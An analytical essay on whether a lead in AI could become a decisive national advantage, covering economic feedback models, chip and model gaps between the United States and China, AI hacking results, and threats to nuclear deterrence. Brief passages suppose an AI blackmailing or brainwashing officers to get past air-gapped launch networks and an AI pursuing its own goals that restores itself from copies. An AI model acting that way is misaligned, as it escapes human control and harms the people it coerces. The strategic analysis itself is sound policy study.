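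A detailed list of research tasks would help track how much of the work AI has taken over. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ proposes one because the standard American database of occupations describes AI research far too broadly. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has already sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only the overall shares.

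To judge whether a small national lead could become a large one, a government would need these figures from both countries, and the dates on which their labs automated each part of their research. American labs already report some of this voluntarily, but in forms that are hard to compare. Neither government can be sure of seeing the other country's figures, and a lab whose doubling times were getting shorter would have good reason to keep that secret.

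## Whether a lead grows or fades as the technology spreads

A small lead in AI could grow large without an intelligence explosion if being ahead brought the leader money, data and chips that the follower lacked. It could also fade, as most technological leads have, because rivals buy, copy or steal what the leader invents.

### Hoarded ideas

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that gradual AI progress can still end in dominance. He started from Paul Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, a great power with a 30-year lead over everyone else could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI made progress ten times as fast, a three-year lead would give the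 same advantage as a 30-year lead did then, and at 100 times the speed, a lead of about four months would be enough.

No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. England passed laws to keep its new machines at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the plans out. Kokotajlo thought an AI project would leak less than a national economy, and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. It could use everyone else's published discoveries while keeping its own secret, and so stay ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to dominate in this way.

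By January 2021 he had realized that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, as he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. If the leader has 300 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. If progress everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 ideas that the follower lacks.

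A leader that makes all its own discoveries can keep the same lead in time as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo compares it to the first of two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart however fast they go. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the gap in seconds shrinks, as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. Kokotajlo concluded that where progress is widely shared, a strong automatic force works against a decisive strategic advantage.

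He made an exception for concentrated progress. He thought a company would probably gain a DSA if 30% of the strategically relevant research happened there at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The exception matters more for countries, since most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. But the lead also has to be long enough. By Kokotajlo's conversion, China's average lag of seven months would equal a 30-year lag during the Industrial Revolution only if progress were about 50 times faster than it was then. If progress were ten times faster, the lag would equal about six years.

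### Outgrowing everyone else

Davidson considers whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. AI and robots could change this, because a country could spend its output on more artificial workers, who would produce more output. A bigger economy would then grow faster. Davidson writes this kind of growth as

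Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose one economy is 1.5 times the size of another, and they start by growing at 3% and 2% a year. After 20 years the larger one is 2.25 times the size of the smaller, after 30 years six times and after 33 years about 50 times. A few months later the equation gives infinite output, so real growth would have to slow down before then. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much at all.

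Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others. Davidson thinks the United States could reach about 70% by leading in AI, and the United States and its allies together already have more than half. Breaking off trade would still reduce output, because no country can make advanced chips alone. But a bloc that expected its economy to double every year might accept a brief fall.

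Davidson finds imitation a much stronger objection. China and Japan grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century partly because they could adopt technology that others had invented. To outgrow the world, a leader would have to stop its own companies from selling their best products abroad. AI is also most valuable in combination with workers and factories, and most of those are outside the United States. An American AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots could then build more robots in Germany.

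He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block the spread of its technology. The United States and its allies might try this against authoritarian countries by extending controls on chips. A bloc that got far enough ahead could then make its lead permanent by seizing resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

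One reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that secrets would become much easier to keep once AI systems did the research, because no humans would know anything worth leaking. That is plausible for research inside a data centre, but less so for a robot or a chip, which a foreign buyer can take apart.

### A model of decisive economic advantage

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a model for the research organisation RAND to find out when leads fade and when they grow. A country has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback puts it out of its follower's reach. This differs from a decisive strategic advantage because whether a much richer country could dominate its rival would still depend on politics and deterrence, which Sytsma leaves aside.

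The model tracks the gaps between two blocs in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how widely their economies use it) and hardware (how much computing capacity they have). The leader begins with a temporary head start in all three. After it ends, the gaps change as follows.

- Change in the technology gap = learning × deployment gap − technology fade × technology gap
- Change in the deployment gap = uptake × technology gap − deployment fade × deployment gap
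- Change in the hardware gap = reinvestment × income gap − hardware fade × hardware gap

Learning is the improvement in AI that comes from using it widely, for example through user data. Uptake is the extra use that better AI attracts. Reinvestment is the extent to which higher income pays for more chips and data centres. The three fade rates are how quickly each gap would close by itself through imitation, saturated markets and the follower's own investment. A fade rate of 0.14 a year would halve a gap in about five years. Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so halving a gap turns a fourfold lead into a twofold one.

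If capital moves quickly to wherever it is most productive, the income gap is the sum of the technology and deployment gaps. Slower investment delays the effect of a technological lead on income, but it cannot stop a lead from growing if technology and deployment already reinforce each other.

An intelligence explosion makes the technology fade rate negative, so that the technology gap feeds itself. But a lead can also grow when all three fade rates are positive. While hardware is plentiful, this happens if

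learning × uptake > technology fade × deployment fade

In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, the "development flywheel", learning and uptake are both 0.9 and the fade rates are 0.2. A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which can sustain a technology gap of 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20. Because that is far more than the original gap of 1, the lead grows.

Hardware becomes a constraint when the leader's advantage in deployment outgrows its advantage in chips. The leader then learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run, so the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap in the first equation and in the income gap. The lead now grows if

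learning × reinvestment > technology fade × (hardware fade − reinvestment)

Reinvestment appears on both sides because extra hardware raises income, which pays for more hardware. In a second case, the "stable gap", learning is 0.2, reinvestment is 0.05 and both fade rates are 0.15. A technology gap of 1 sustains a hardware gap of 0.05/(0.15 − 0.05), or 0.5. That hardware gap sustains a technology gap of only 0.67, so the lead shrinks.

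The table applies the two conditions to these cases and to a "scaling wall", in which AI progress runs into limits. The last column gives the long-run speed that the equations imply if nothing else changes.

| Case | What widens the gap | What closes it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall, plentiful hardware | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | Halves every 4 years |
| Stable gap, scarce hardware | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 | Halves every 32 years |
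| Stable gap, plentiful hardware | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | Doubles every 5 years |
| Flywheel, scarce hardware | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | Doubles every 4.5 years |
| Flywheel, plentiful hardware | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | Doubles every year |

The "stable gap" closes so slowly that a government would hardly notice. It closes only because hardware is scarce. With enough chips, the same learning and fade rates would produce a growing lead. In the flywheel case, though, scarcity slows the leader but cannot stop it, because the leader uses its higher income to keep buying more hardware than the follower can afford.

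### What the simulations add

Nobody knows the real values of these rates, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, drawing most of the values at random from wide ranges. The lead faded in 20 to 24% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In 39 to 62% of runs, the leader finished with at least 100 times the follower's income, which requires its economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the remaining runs the lead was growing, but after 20 years the leader's income averaged only about 30% more than the follower's.

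A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. When investment responded quickly, a hundredfold gap appeared in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% of runs with a two-year head start. But the share of runs in which the lead faded hardly changed. As in the example of the 10% lead that shrinks or grows by 20% a year, whether a lead grows or fades depends on the feedback, not on the size of the lead.

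These shares are not forecasts, because about 96% of the hundredfold gaps came from runs with an intelligence explosion, and the way Sytsma chose the values made explosions common. Sytsma's technology rate is negative when the gap closes by itself and positive when the gap widens by itself. Sytsma drew the rate evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in 62.5% of draws. The upper limit is also rough. Sytsma took the software speed-up that Eth and Davidson considered plausible, then assumed that half of it matters for technology in general and that a quarter of that half survives imitation.

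The results differ sharply depending on whether an intelligence explosion occurs. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have included one, and 1,942 of those (roughly 78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 (about 5%) did, and the lead faded in more than half. The same model would therefore give about a 13% chance of a hundredfold gap if an explosion had a 10% chance of happening, and 42% if it had a 50% chance. These figures also depend on the rates for learning and uptake, which Sytsma drew evenly between 0 and 1 because no evidence exists on either.

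Of the 82 cases without an explosion, 80 came from reinvesting income in hardware. A pure flywheel is rare because growing deployment soon runs short of chips, and the lead then depends on who can buy more.

Sytsma also tested two policies for a follower that waits until the leader has five times its income. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips, supply chains and infrastructure. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

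| Policy and strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Acting earlier helps most when there is an explosion. In that case, strong denial prevents about 25% of hundredfold gaps if the follower starts early. The right-hand column rests on only about 80 runs, but the difference between the columns is too large to be sampling error. Denial can break a feedback loop that runs through hardware and income, but it does little against AI that improves itself.

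The United States leads in AI and is also the country restricting chip exports. In Sytsma's model, these controls would widen the gap with China. China's closest equivalent would be to withhold the materials and parts that robots need, which would slow American factories more than American AI research.

Sytsma's model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that the leader never loses control of it. Without the first assumption, a DEA would still be possible but would probably develop more slowly while human work still mattered. The model also leaves out trade in goods between the blocs, alliances and war. It keeps the fade rates constant, although a follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to copy it. Sytsma notes that if catch-up intensified as the gap grew, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would level off at some very large size.

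### A steady lag in models

By late 2026, the gap between the best open-weight models and the best proprietary ones had widened slightly, but too little to count as a trend. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the open-weight models about three months behind, or seven points on its index. For the period since January 2026, it put them four months behind, or eight points.

Another measure suggests that open models are catching up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts them 4.4 months behind closed models, based on the length of the tasks each can complete. That length has been doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, and the other measurements show little sign of open models catching up that fast.

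The measured lag of open models depends more on the choice of test than on the date. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to a public test, even unintentionally, so the longer lag is probably closer to the truth. Open models also lag further on some practical skills than on Epoch AI's index. They trailed by about seven months on a furniture assembly test from Epoch's *Open-weight models*.

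The lag also fluctuates with each release. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 in October on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three points behind the leader. By early December, Kimi was about three months behind. A lag in open-weight models is also only a rough guide to China's position, because American models can lag too. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Kimi.

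### A widening gap in chips

The United States has a much larger lead in hardware. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, while the United States would keep its advantage in total computing power. The second prediction held up better. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Since 2022, 72% of computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to the analysis of customs records in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These shares roughly match Kahl's estimate.

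China's difficulty is clearest in its own best hardware, such as Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest for AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 already has.

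The difference in production is larger still, and it is growing. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. In that case, Nvidia would have 11 times as much of the fast memory that AI chips need and would get nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, for a combined advantage of about 99 to 1. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

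This gap is widening in large part because export controls keep foreign memory and advanced manufacturing equipment away from Huawei, and a change of policy could narrow it quickly. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Smuggling already narrows the gap. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of all China's computing power, although the figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of these chips may have come through Malaysia, since China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from there in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

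### How ideas get across

Since 2023, China has not fallen further behind at anything like the rate its shortage of chips would suggest. At the disadvantage in research speed that Parrack estimated, a Chinese lab working entirely alone would fall almost six months further behind every year.

The most likely explanation is imitation, though skilled Chinese engineering would have the same effect. Much of the imitation doesn't require spying. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph of how performance improved with more computing time. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training techniques for its own reasoning model, R1.

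Developers also learn from a rival's model by distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. A company that sells the public access to its model can watch for customers who collect outputs on a large scale, but it cannot keep the outputs secret.

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, the technology spreads further without any effort by the leader or the follower. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best AI from a year or less before. Even security fixes can help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after the developers had published the fixes but before they sent them to users.

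Theft could be faster than any of these, because a stolen model works immediately. But stolen knowledge still takes time to use. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but, as Kokotajlo points out, still needed four more years to build its first bomb. A country that stole an AI model wouldn't need a new factory, but it would need enough chips to run the model on a large scale, and China is short of chips.

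### The direction of the feedback

A lag can hold steady while strong feedback effects both widen and narrow it. In Sytsma's terms, the American lead in deployment and hardware may be widening the technology gap about as fast as imitation closes it. If so, blocking imitation would make the lead grow even without an intelligence explosion. At the rate implied by Parrack's estimate, two years without imitation would stretch a seven-month lag to about 18 months, roughly the lead that Anthropic hopes for.

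The United States would find it costly to block imitation for long. China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, and the extra income helps American companies buy more chips. But the American companies earn that income by selling access to their models, which also makes distillation possible. Sytsma drew the rates for reinvestment and imitation independently, so some of the simulated leaders reinvest heavily and leak very little, a combination that a real leader would have trouble achieving.

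A lab that used its best model only for its own research could live for a while on investors' or government money. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" in this way and thought they could last about five years without much revenue. Anthropic took a small step in that direction by releasing Mythos Preview only to selected partners, although it still sells other models to the public. Rivals of a lab that went quiet would have no outputs to copy, but they could still recruit its staff, read what it published or break into its computers.

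The record up to late 2026 therefore gives little support to the idea that ordinary economic feedback is already putting the United States out of China's reach. It is weaker evidence about a future in which AI does most of the research, because Chinese labs have never had to keep up with a rival that works that way. In Sytsma's simulations, hundredfold gaps took about ten years on average to open with an intelligence explosion, and longer without one. A follower that was falling behind only because of chips and income would have years to notice and respond, as long as the leader could not disarm it first.

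## Whether an AI leader could disable a nuclear-armed rival

A country that can answer any attack with a nuclear strike is very hard to conquer, even if it is far behind in everything else. If advanced AI does not change that, a state could fall years behind in AI and still keep its territory and government. But if AI lets the leading state take away a rival's ability to retaliate, a much shorter lead could be decisive.

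In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to show how much a nuclear arsenal can do. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea, about 7% of that of the United States, and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but it cannot safely invade, and it has failed to make the Kim family give up its weapons programme.

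North Korea is an imperfect test of nuclear deterrence because nobody invaded it between the end of the Korean War in 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006 either. That was partly because China backed it and it could bombard Seoul with conventional weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace use Russia as an example in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026). The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, yet Washington has little leverage over Moscow on anything Moscow might risk nuclear war to keep.

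Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can keep bidding even after its army has lost, so it may win if it cares more about what is at stake. An AI leader with a vastly bigger economy and better drones would still have to compete this way against a nuclear-armed rival.

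To get out of the auction, the leader would have to destroy its rival's arsenal in what strategists call a "splendid first strike", cut the links between the rival's leaders and their weapons, or build defences that could stop retaliation.

### What no intelligence could do

Fearon doubts that AI will make any of these reliable. He objects that anyone who can credit a future AI with every power that physics allows can always invent a threat that has no answer. But racing to build such an AI would make little sense, he argues, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. He thinks it is more useful to ask what a superintelligence could not do.

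Fearon considers whether AI could break into the network that carries a country's launch orders. He answers that the country could disconnect that network from all others (air-gapping). He has no answer if the AI then gets around the gap by blackmailing or brainwashing the officers who run the network, or the country's leaders, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in a world where AI could do that.

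Even if AI made a perfect missile shield possible, the rival could deliver its weapons in other ways, such as by undersea drone or smuggling. Fearon says only that it "would really be something" if AI could also catch every smuggler. The leader therefore needs either mind control or a perfect shield combined with near-perfect surveillance of its coasts and borders, both of which are much less plausible than a better sensor.

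Fearon also describes limits that would apply to any intelligence. Some come from physics, such as the speed of light, and others from chance. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the choice before the order goes out. Complexity also limits prediction, because whether a crisis becomes a war depends on a huge number of small interactions that no one can observe. Nobody can test a disarming strike in advance, because it would happen once, against an enemy trying to hide, and any rehearsal would depend on simulations full of assumptions.

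The coin toss is the weakest of these limits because it only prevents prediction. An enemy who can see a submarine doesn't need to predict its route, even if the captain chose it at random.

The lack of testing is a much more serious obstacle, because it would affect even an attacker whose technology worked. Suppose the attacker must destroy 100 targets at once and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. Its chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Two independent attempts at each target would raise the overall chance to about 99%. But the attempts would not be independent if both relied on the same mistaken map of the targets, and the attacker might discover the mistake only by attacking.

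Edward Geist, a RAND researcher cited by Fearon, goes further and argues that finding every weapon at once by combining data from many kinds of sensor may be too hard for any computer, especially if the defender keeps adding decoys. Geist also thinks AI could make military deception more effective and act as what Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* calls a "fog of war machine". Winter-Levy is less sure that the problem is strictly unsolvable. Mathematical results of this kind often concern the hardest possible cases, and a real country's decoys might be easier to detect.

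### What a nearly perfect strike would leave

China has about 600 nuclear warheads, according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a 2026 essay. A strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave 30, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani think even that few would cause unacceptable damage. The table shows the average number that would reach the United States if China could launch all its surviving warheads.

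| Share of 600 warheads destroyed | Warheads left | Get through if defences stop half | Get through if defences stop 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 30 | 6 |
| 95% | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| 99% | 6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

The real outcome could be much better or worse than the average, because a submarine carries many warheads. An attack that missed one submarine might leave far more than 30 warheads, and one that missed nothing would leave none.

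Strategists disagree about how much these differences matter. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says most academics who study deterrence think a 90% effective strike is of little use, because the remaining 10% of the rival's weapons would still devastate the attacker. American policy, however, has long been based on damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, an AI that raised the effectiveness of a strike from 90% to 99% would be valuable even if nobody ever launched the strike, because American threats to escalate would become more believable and China might back down in a crisis.

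How much retaliation a leader will accept also depends on what it values. In comments below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author argues that an authoritarian government might accept more losses than a democratic one, and so might attack with a smaller lead. An AI pursuing its own goals might accept almost any losses, because it could restore itself from copies. A government that cared only about its citizens' safety would need an almost perfect strike.

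### The case that a large lead could disarm a rival

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that deterrence has survived because disarming a rival is too expensive, not because it is impossible. An attacker would have to find the submarines and mobile launchers, destroy the fixed missiles before they could fire, and intercept whatever was left. Pimpale thinks technologies that already exist in some form could do much of this if a country could afford enough of them. By the mid-2030s, AI might make them affordable by taking over most of the design, engineering and paperwork.

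The argument depends on how much one side must spend to offset a dollar of the other side's spending. Jervis posed this question, and Pimpale calls the amount the cost-exchange ratio. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million for a missile, the defender gains the cost advantage.

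That example needs costs to fall a hundredfold, but in the same article Pimpale predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Since interceptors often miss and decoys cost much less than missiles, the rival would still have the advantage.

Even a tenfold fall in costs looks hard to achieve on Pimpale's own accounting. At two American rocket companies, research and development accounts for 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales for another 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% goes on producing and launching the goods. If AI made only the first two categories free, total costs would fall by a factor of just two to three. Pimpale expects production to become cheaper too, since it includes a lot of engineering work and many parts are expensive only because companies make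 so few of them. For example, an instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

The example also assumes that the rival's costs do not fall, which is plausible for a country without advanced AI. But if Chinese AI remains seven months behind American AI, it can make Chinese missiles and decoys cheaper seven months later.

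In a longer paper, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says that only the United States and China could attempt such a strike, and estimates that preparing it would take two to five years once one of them had a large enough lead. Missile defences would only have to stop the warheads that the first strike missed. The United States has 44 suitable interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. If 30 Chinese warheads survived and China used no decoys, those interceptors would stop about 20 of them. Pimpale thinks AI could make it affordable to put about 100,000 interceptors in space.

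An ordinary lead would probably run out during those two to five years. A follower that stayed seven months behind would reach the leader's starting level long before the leader finished building. Pimpale's scenario therefore requires a lead that is already long or keeps widening.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also argues that deterrence survived the Cold War partly because new weapons arrived slowly enough for the other side to adjust. If the United States had suddenly acquired a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. The essay predicts that AI will compress years or even centuries of military research into a much shorter time.

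Even so, it concludes that the United States could "probably not" overcome China's deterrent. A surviving arsenal gives a country time, which it can use to make the arsenal safer from attack if it has its own AI. Russia has many more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it would benefit less from that time. The smaller nuclear states would be the easiest to disarm.

Pruet and colleagues give an example with a much shorter timeline. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before by 2030, the field would make about a century of progress by 2040. The United States is building 12 Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles for decades. Before the last one went on its first deployment, submarine detection would be 50 years beyond the level expected when that submarine retired.

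This example concerns scientific knowledge, and a navy would still have to build and deploy the sensors. The same AI could design quieter engines and better decoys. But a navy can update its acoustic detection software much faster than it can replace a submarine's engine, so equally fast research on both sides could still favour the side hunting submarines. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, but if research ran ten times faster, 20 years of progress would take two.

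Even before new submarines are ready, a navy could keep its existing ones close to home, where it can protect them, or play recorded engine noise to confuse enemies listening for them. Fearon passes on a suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, the nuclear powers could put submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of enemy submarine hunters.

### Whether countermeasures can keep up

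Both sides accept that AI would improve the tools for finding and stopping nuclear weapons, and that threatened states would respond. They disagree mainly about which would happen faster. Winter-Levy compares the time it takes to turn AI progress into a military advantage with the time it takes a rival to adapt. If both clocks start when the leader begins a project, then

time exposed = time to notice + time to respond − time the leader needs

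The rival is never exposed if the result is zero or less. The table gives three examples, in months. The leader's 36-month figure for a missile shield matches the Trump administration's estimate for Golden Dome, its planned national missile defence. The other figures are illustrative.

| Leader's project | Leader needs | Rival notices after | Response takes | Rival is exposed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
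| National missile shield | 36 | 6 | 24 | No time |
| Network of ocean sensors | 36 | 12 | 36 | 12 |
| Better analysis of existing satellite images | 3 | 12 | 6 | 15 |

A missile shield gives a rival the most warning, since the rival can see it being built and add more missiles in the meantime. A shield in space is also easy to overwhelm at a single point because its interceptors have to be spread around the planet. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says the United States would need more than 1,600 space-based interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean missile.

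A state could improve its image analysis without any visible change. Winter-Levy says the United States probably already collects more data on mobile launchers than its analysts can examine, and a rival might not know that AI had suddenly made that data usable. But the rival could protect its launchers cheaply with netting over roads, dummy launchers and faster vehicles. None of these measures requires advanced AI, and the rival could start on them before it knew of a threat, in which case its launchers might never be exposed.

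Pimpale expects the leader's better AI to defeat each countermeasure faster than the rival can invent the next. This would be a more serious problem for the rival in a contest between two pieces of software than in one where the leader has to launch satellites and the rival only has to move its trucks.

The Cold War is the best evidence on how quickly states adapt, and it does not fully support either side. From about the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy says the Soviet Union was somewhat slow to respond, but that the American advantage never made a splendid first strike possible. Pimpale gives that advantage more weight, and adds that a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, a new missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet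 silos. Despite its strong incentive to protect its arsenal, the Soviet Union had left parts of it vulnerable for years, yet the United States did not attack.

A government would also have to judge its own technology correctly. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that people often overrate a new technology at first and may later underrate it. A leader could launch a strike that failed because it overrated its AI, or never use a decisive advantage because it underrated the technology. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe it, and then whether to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons on that basis.

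Countermeasures that preserve deterrence can also make the world more dangerous. Goldstein and Salib (2025) suggest in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that a frightened state might let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically if its leaders die. Either would make a disarming strike less likely to succeed but an accidental launch more likely. Horowitz expects states to take fewer such risks with AI when they are confident that their weapons would survive an attack.

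### Command networks and the lead in hacking

An attacker that cannot find every weapon might try to block the order to fire. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to help. Hacking could delay a response while the attacker hunted for the remaining weapons. Fearon agrees that the disruption would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the command network recovered.

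Nuclear states have prepared for the loss of their command networks. The American network consists of more than 150 systems, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister telling them what to do if an attack destroys the government. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible even if its leaders were dead, though Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. An attacker also can't safely test its software on the real network, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of a war.

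The nearest thing so far to a one-sided lead in hacking came in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By June the number had passed ten thousand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Mythos was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network designed by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), succeeding in three of ten attempts.

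OpenAI almost caught up within a month. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same attack in two of ten attempts, too close to Mythos' result for the difference to mean much. A newer version of Mythos then succeeded in six of ten, according to AISI, and became the first model to complete the institute's second simulation. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. A competitor that catches up in general ability will therefore probably catch up in hacking too.

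The one-month lead was over another American company. The lag of the best Chinese models matters more for the balance between states, and at six to seven months it is long enough for a government to use. A stock of secret flaws could also outlast the lead that produced it, because each flaw stays useful until someone else finds and repairs it.

Mythos did not disable any state, but this is only partly reassuring because Anthropic's partners used it to repair their software, not to attack anyone. AISI's simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. Nuclear command networks are probably among the best protected in the world, and Goldstein and Salib point out that the weapons themselves are not connected to a network that anyone could hack.

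Also, no government is publicly known to have tried to use Mythos against a nuclear arsenal, so its failure to disable one proves little. The Council on Foreign Relations article cites reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, to work on offensive operations. If such work produced a way into a rival's command network, both governments would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

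### The American atomic monopoly

A state with a unique weapon does not automatically dominate the others. From 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic weapons, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded to the blockade by flying supplies into the city.

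The United States had political reasons not to attack, besides its small stock of bombs and the prospect of a war in Europe. Winter-Levy says American leaders doubted the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear strike and did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

The US nuclear monopoly shows that a country can have a weapon nobody else has and still fail to get its way, even against a rival with no nuclear weapons. It is much weaker evidence about an AI leader that could win quickly and with few losses.

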